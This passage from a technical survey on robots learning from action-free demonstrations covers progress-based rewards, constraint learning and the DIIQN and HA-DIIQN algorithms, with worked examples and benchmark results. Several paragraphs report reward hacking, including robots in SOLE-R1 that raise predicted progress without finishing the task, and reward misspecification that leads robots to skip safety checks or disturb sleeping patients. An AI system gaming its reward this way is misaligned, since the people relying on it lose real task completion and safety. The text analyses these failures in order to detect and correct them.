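Labeling progress assumes that the demonstrator ended in the right place. If the diner walks to the closed noodle shop, the locked door gets a label of 1, and the robot will get there faster than the diner did. Lee and colleagues warn that their method "inherits any biases of the demonstrator". The delivery example suggests that the method need not inherit a slow route, but it does inherit a mistaken goal. Some tasks, such as keeping watch over a building, have no final state, and Li and colleagues leave those to future work.

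The reward also doesn't penalize side effects that leave no trace in the state. If the robot spills half the coffee on the way, the final state may get a low value because it looks unlike the recorded ones. But the parcel still arrives and the final state looks the same when the robot wakes the patients beside the short corridor, so it would take that corridor every time. Interpolation adds to the risk because it assigns intermediate labels to any path between two trusted states, even one across a flower bed.

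Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, interpret detours in the opposite way. Their method assumes that the demonstrator acted safely and knew what to avoid. It searches for paths that the demonstrator could have taken and that score better on the task's objective, and concludes that each of them crosses something unsafe. It would keep the robot away from the sleeping patients, but it would also rule out the short corridor when the demonstrator was merely over-cautious. The learner has to know how each path scores and which moves the demonstrator's controls allowed, so it wouldn't mistake the missing diagonal moves in the grid world for evidence of danger.

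Elapsed time can also be a poor measure of progress within a recording. *Event2Reward* (2026) points out that a model trained on successful recordings may predict rising progress even when a robot has stalled or is undoing its work. It therefore also trains on real robot runs, including failed ones, with labelled events that show how progress changed. The dataset draws on about 100,000 raw records of such runs. A useful step, on the other hand, may not seem to bring the goal closer. Many of the people who put toppings on ice cream shook the jar to check the robot's grip. Shaking doesn't move the jar any closer to its goal, so a robot that maximises progress has a reason to skip the check.

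A robot can also exploit errors in a progress estimate. *SOLE-R1* (2026) tested general vision-language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini, as the only source of reward for reinforcement learning. The robots mostly learned to raise the predicted progress without completing the task. The paper's own specialised model more often failed in a safer way, by giving a reward too weak or noisy to learn from.

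An imperfect progress estimate may be more useful for detecting problems than as a reward. *Robometer* detects failures from drops or stalls in predicted progress, and *Reward-DAgger* (2026) uses progress to decide when to ask a person to take over and correct the robot. The policy then learns from the corrections. Relying on a person's corrections makes sense if that person can do the task better than the robot, but a constrained demonstrator often can't.

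### Using recordings as advice

Unlike in pure imitation, a robot using DIIQN receives the task's true reward after every move, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Like Price and Boutilier's 2003 learner, it uses the demonstrator to learn faster and its own reward to evaluate the results. DIIQN extends DQN, a standard algorithm that trains a network $Q(s,a)$ to predict the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$.

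The recordings contain no actions, so DIIQN infers them while it explores. It compares each of its own moves with the recorded moves. If its move is closer to a recorded move than any earlier one was, it assigns its own action to that recorded move and stores the remaining distance as an error. This method needs no separate network, unlike BCO's inverse dynamics model, and its guesses improve as the robot reaches more of the demonstrator's states.

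At each step, DIIQN looks for a recorded state similar to its own. If it finds one, it learns both from its own action $a$ and from the demonstrator's inferred action $a_E$. The demonstrator's share of the update is

$$\Phi=\min\Big(\sigma\big(\beta\,[Q(s,a_E)-Q(s,a)]\big)\cdot w,\ \ \epsilon\Big),$$

and the robot's own experience gets the remaining $1-\Phi$. The first factor is high when the demonstrator's action has the higher predicted return. The weight $w$ rises from 0 to 1 as the network trains on states in that region, and $\epsilon$ is 1 minus the error of the inferred action as a share of the largest possible error. With $\beta=1$ and full weight after 150,000 updates, the rule gives:

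| Situation | Advantage of the demonstrator's action | $w$ | $\epsilon$ | Demonstrator's share $\Phi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 100 updates in the region | 2 | 0.39 | 0.9 | 0.34 |
| After 150,000 updates | 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.88 |
| The same, but with a doubtful inferred action | 2 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| The robot has found a better action | −2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.12 |

In Space Invaders, the demonstrator's share rose for the first 1.5 million steps, stayed level for the next million, and then fell to nearly zero by the end of training.

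The update for the demonstrator's action is flawed because it uses the reward the robot received for its own action. This does no harm in a maze where every step gives the same reward. But if the robot knocks over a cup and loses 5 points, the update also counts that loss against the demonstrator's action, even though the demonstrator may have passed the cup safely.

### What the advice was worth

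Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis tested DIIQN on five simplified Atari games. The demonstrators were several DQN agents whose training had stopped at a mediocre score. After 5 million steps, DIIQN scored 24% to 130% higher than plain DQN in four of the games. In Freeway, which DQN learns easily, the two scored about the same.

DIIQN also beat its demonstrators, while BCO, GAIfO and ORIL didn't in any of the three games used for that comparison. This is weak evidence about the quality of those methods, because none of them received the game's reward. Plain DQN is the fairer comparison, and it can also surpass these demonstrators if it trains for long enough, since they were DQN agents whose training had stopped early. The recordings mainly saved training time, and the reward made it possible to do better than the demonstrators.

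DIIQN scored higher with more recorded moves, though the gains shrank as moves were added. In Space Invaders, where the demonstrators scored 95, it scored 115 with 15,000 recorded moves, 170 with 30,000 and 186 with 100,000. It also did better when it used only recorded states that closely matched its own, scoring 186 with a 97% similarity threshold and 126 with an 85% threshold.

An engineer has to choose a similarity measure for each environment. In these games, the player's position takes up only one or two pixels, so moving the player would barely change a plain count of differing pixels. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis gave more weight to the layers of the image with few active pixels. DIIQN also works only with a fixed list of actions, so it can't yet control an arm that moves smoothly in any direction.

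### When the robot has different actions

HA-DIIQN is a variant for robots that can't make the demonstrator's moves. If the error of an inferred action stays high, HA-DIIQN treats the recorded move as infeasible and searches for a *bridge*, a short path of the robot's own moves that rejoins the demonstrator's path further on.

For example, suppose the demonstrator moves right and then up, and the robot can move only diagonally. The robot can't reach the demonstrator's next position in one step, but one diagonal step takes it to the position after that. HA-DIIQN stores the first action of the shortest bridge it has found and learns from that action instead of the demonstrator's. In one of the two test mazes, it searched up to four steps ahead for the robot and three for the demonstrator.

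A high error may only mean that the robot hasn't tried the move yet, a problem that also affects EF-GAIfO's feasibility weights. HA-DIIQN handles this better in one respect, because it looks for a substitute instead of fading the move out, and it reclassifies the move if the error later falls. Its drawback is that searching the robot's stored experience takes more computation as the memory grows.

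In a two-dimensional maze where the robot shared some of the demonstrator's actions, HA-DIIQN found the best route after 43,000 steps, DIIQN after 90,000 and DQN after 121,000. In a second maze, the demonstrator pushed a rolling ball horizontally and vertically, but the robot could push it only diagonally. HA-DIIQN reached a normalised reward of 0.95 within 211,000 steps, while DIIQN and DQN reached only 0.83 after about 300,000, so the recordings gave almost no benefit without bridges.

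### When the reward is wrong

With a correct reward, DIIQN can fix errors that a progress label can't. A robot rewarded for getting a bowl of noodles receives nothing at the closed shop, so it can learn to go elsewhere no matter how many recordings lead there. The over-cautious person's detour is also easy to correct. Once the robot has tried both corridors often enough to learn that the short one returns 10 and the long one 6, the demonstrator's share for the long one drops to about 0.02 (with $\beta=1$), and the robot takes the short one.

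The same rule can also lead the robot to stop following a demonstrator who was right. Suppose the person avoids the short corridor because of the sleeping patients, but the engineer's reward counts only time and energy. The robot still observes returns of 10 for the short corridor and 6 for the long one, so it takes the short corridor every time. Its true return is then 3, compared with 5.4 for an exact copy of the person.

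More training would only reinforce the robot's choice of the wrong corridor. An engineer could look for such cases by logging the states where the network is well trained and the inferred action is reliable, but $\Phi$ is close to 0. In these states the reward conflicts with the demonstrator's choices, and the engineer can ask the demonstrator about them before the robot starts work.
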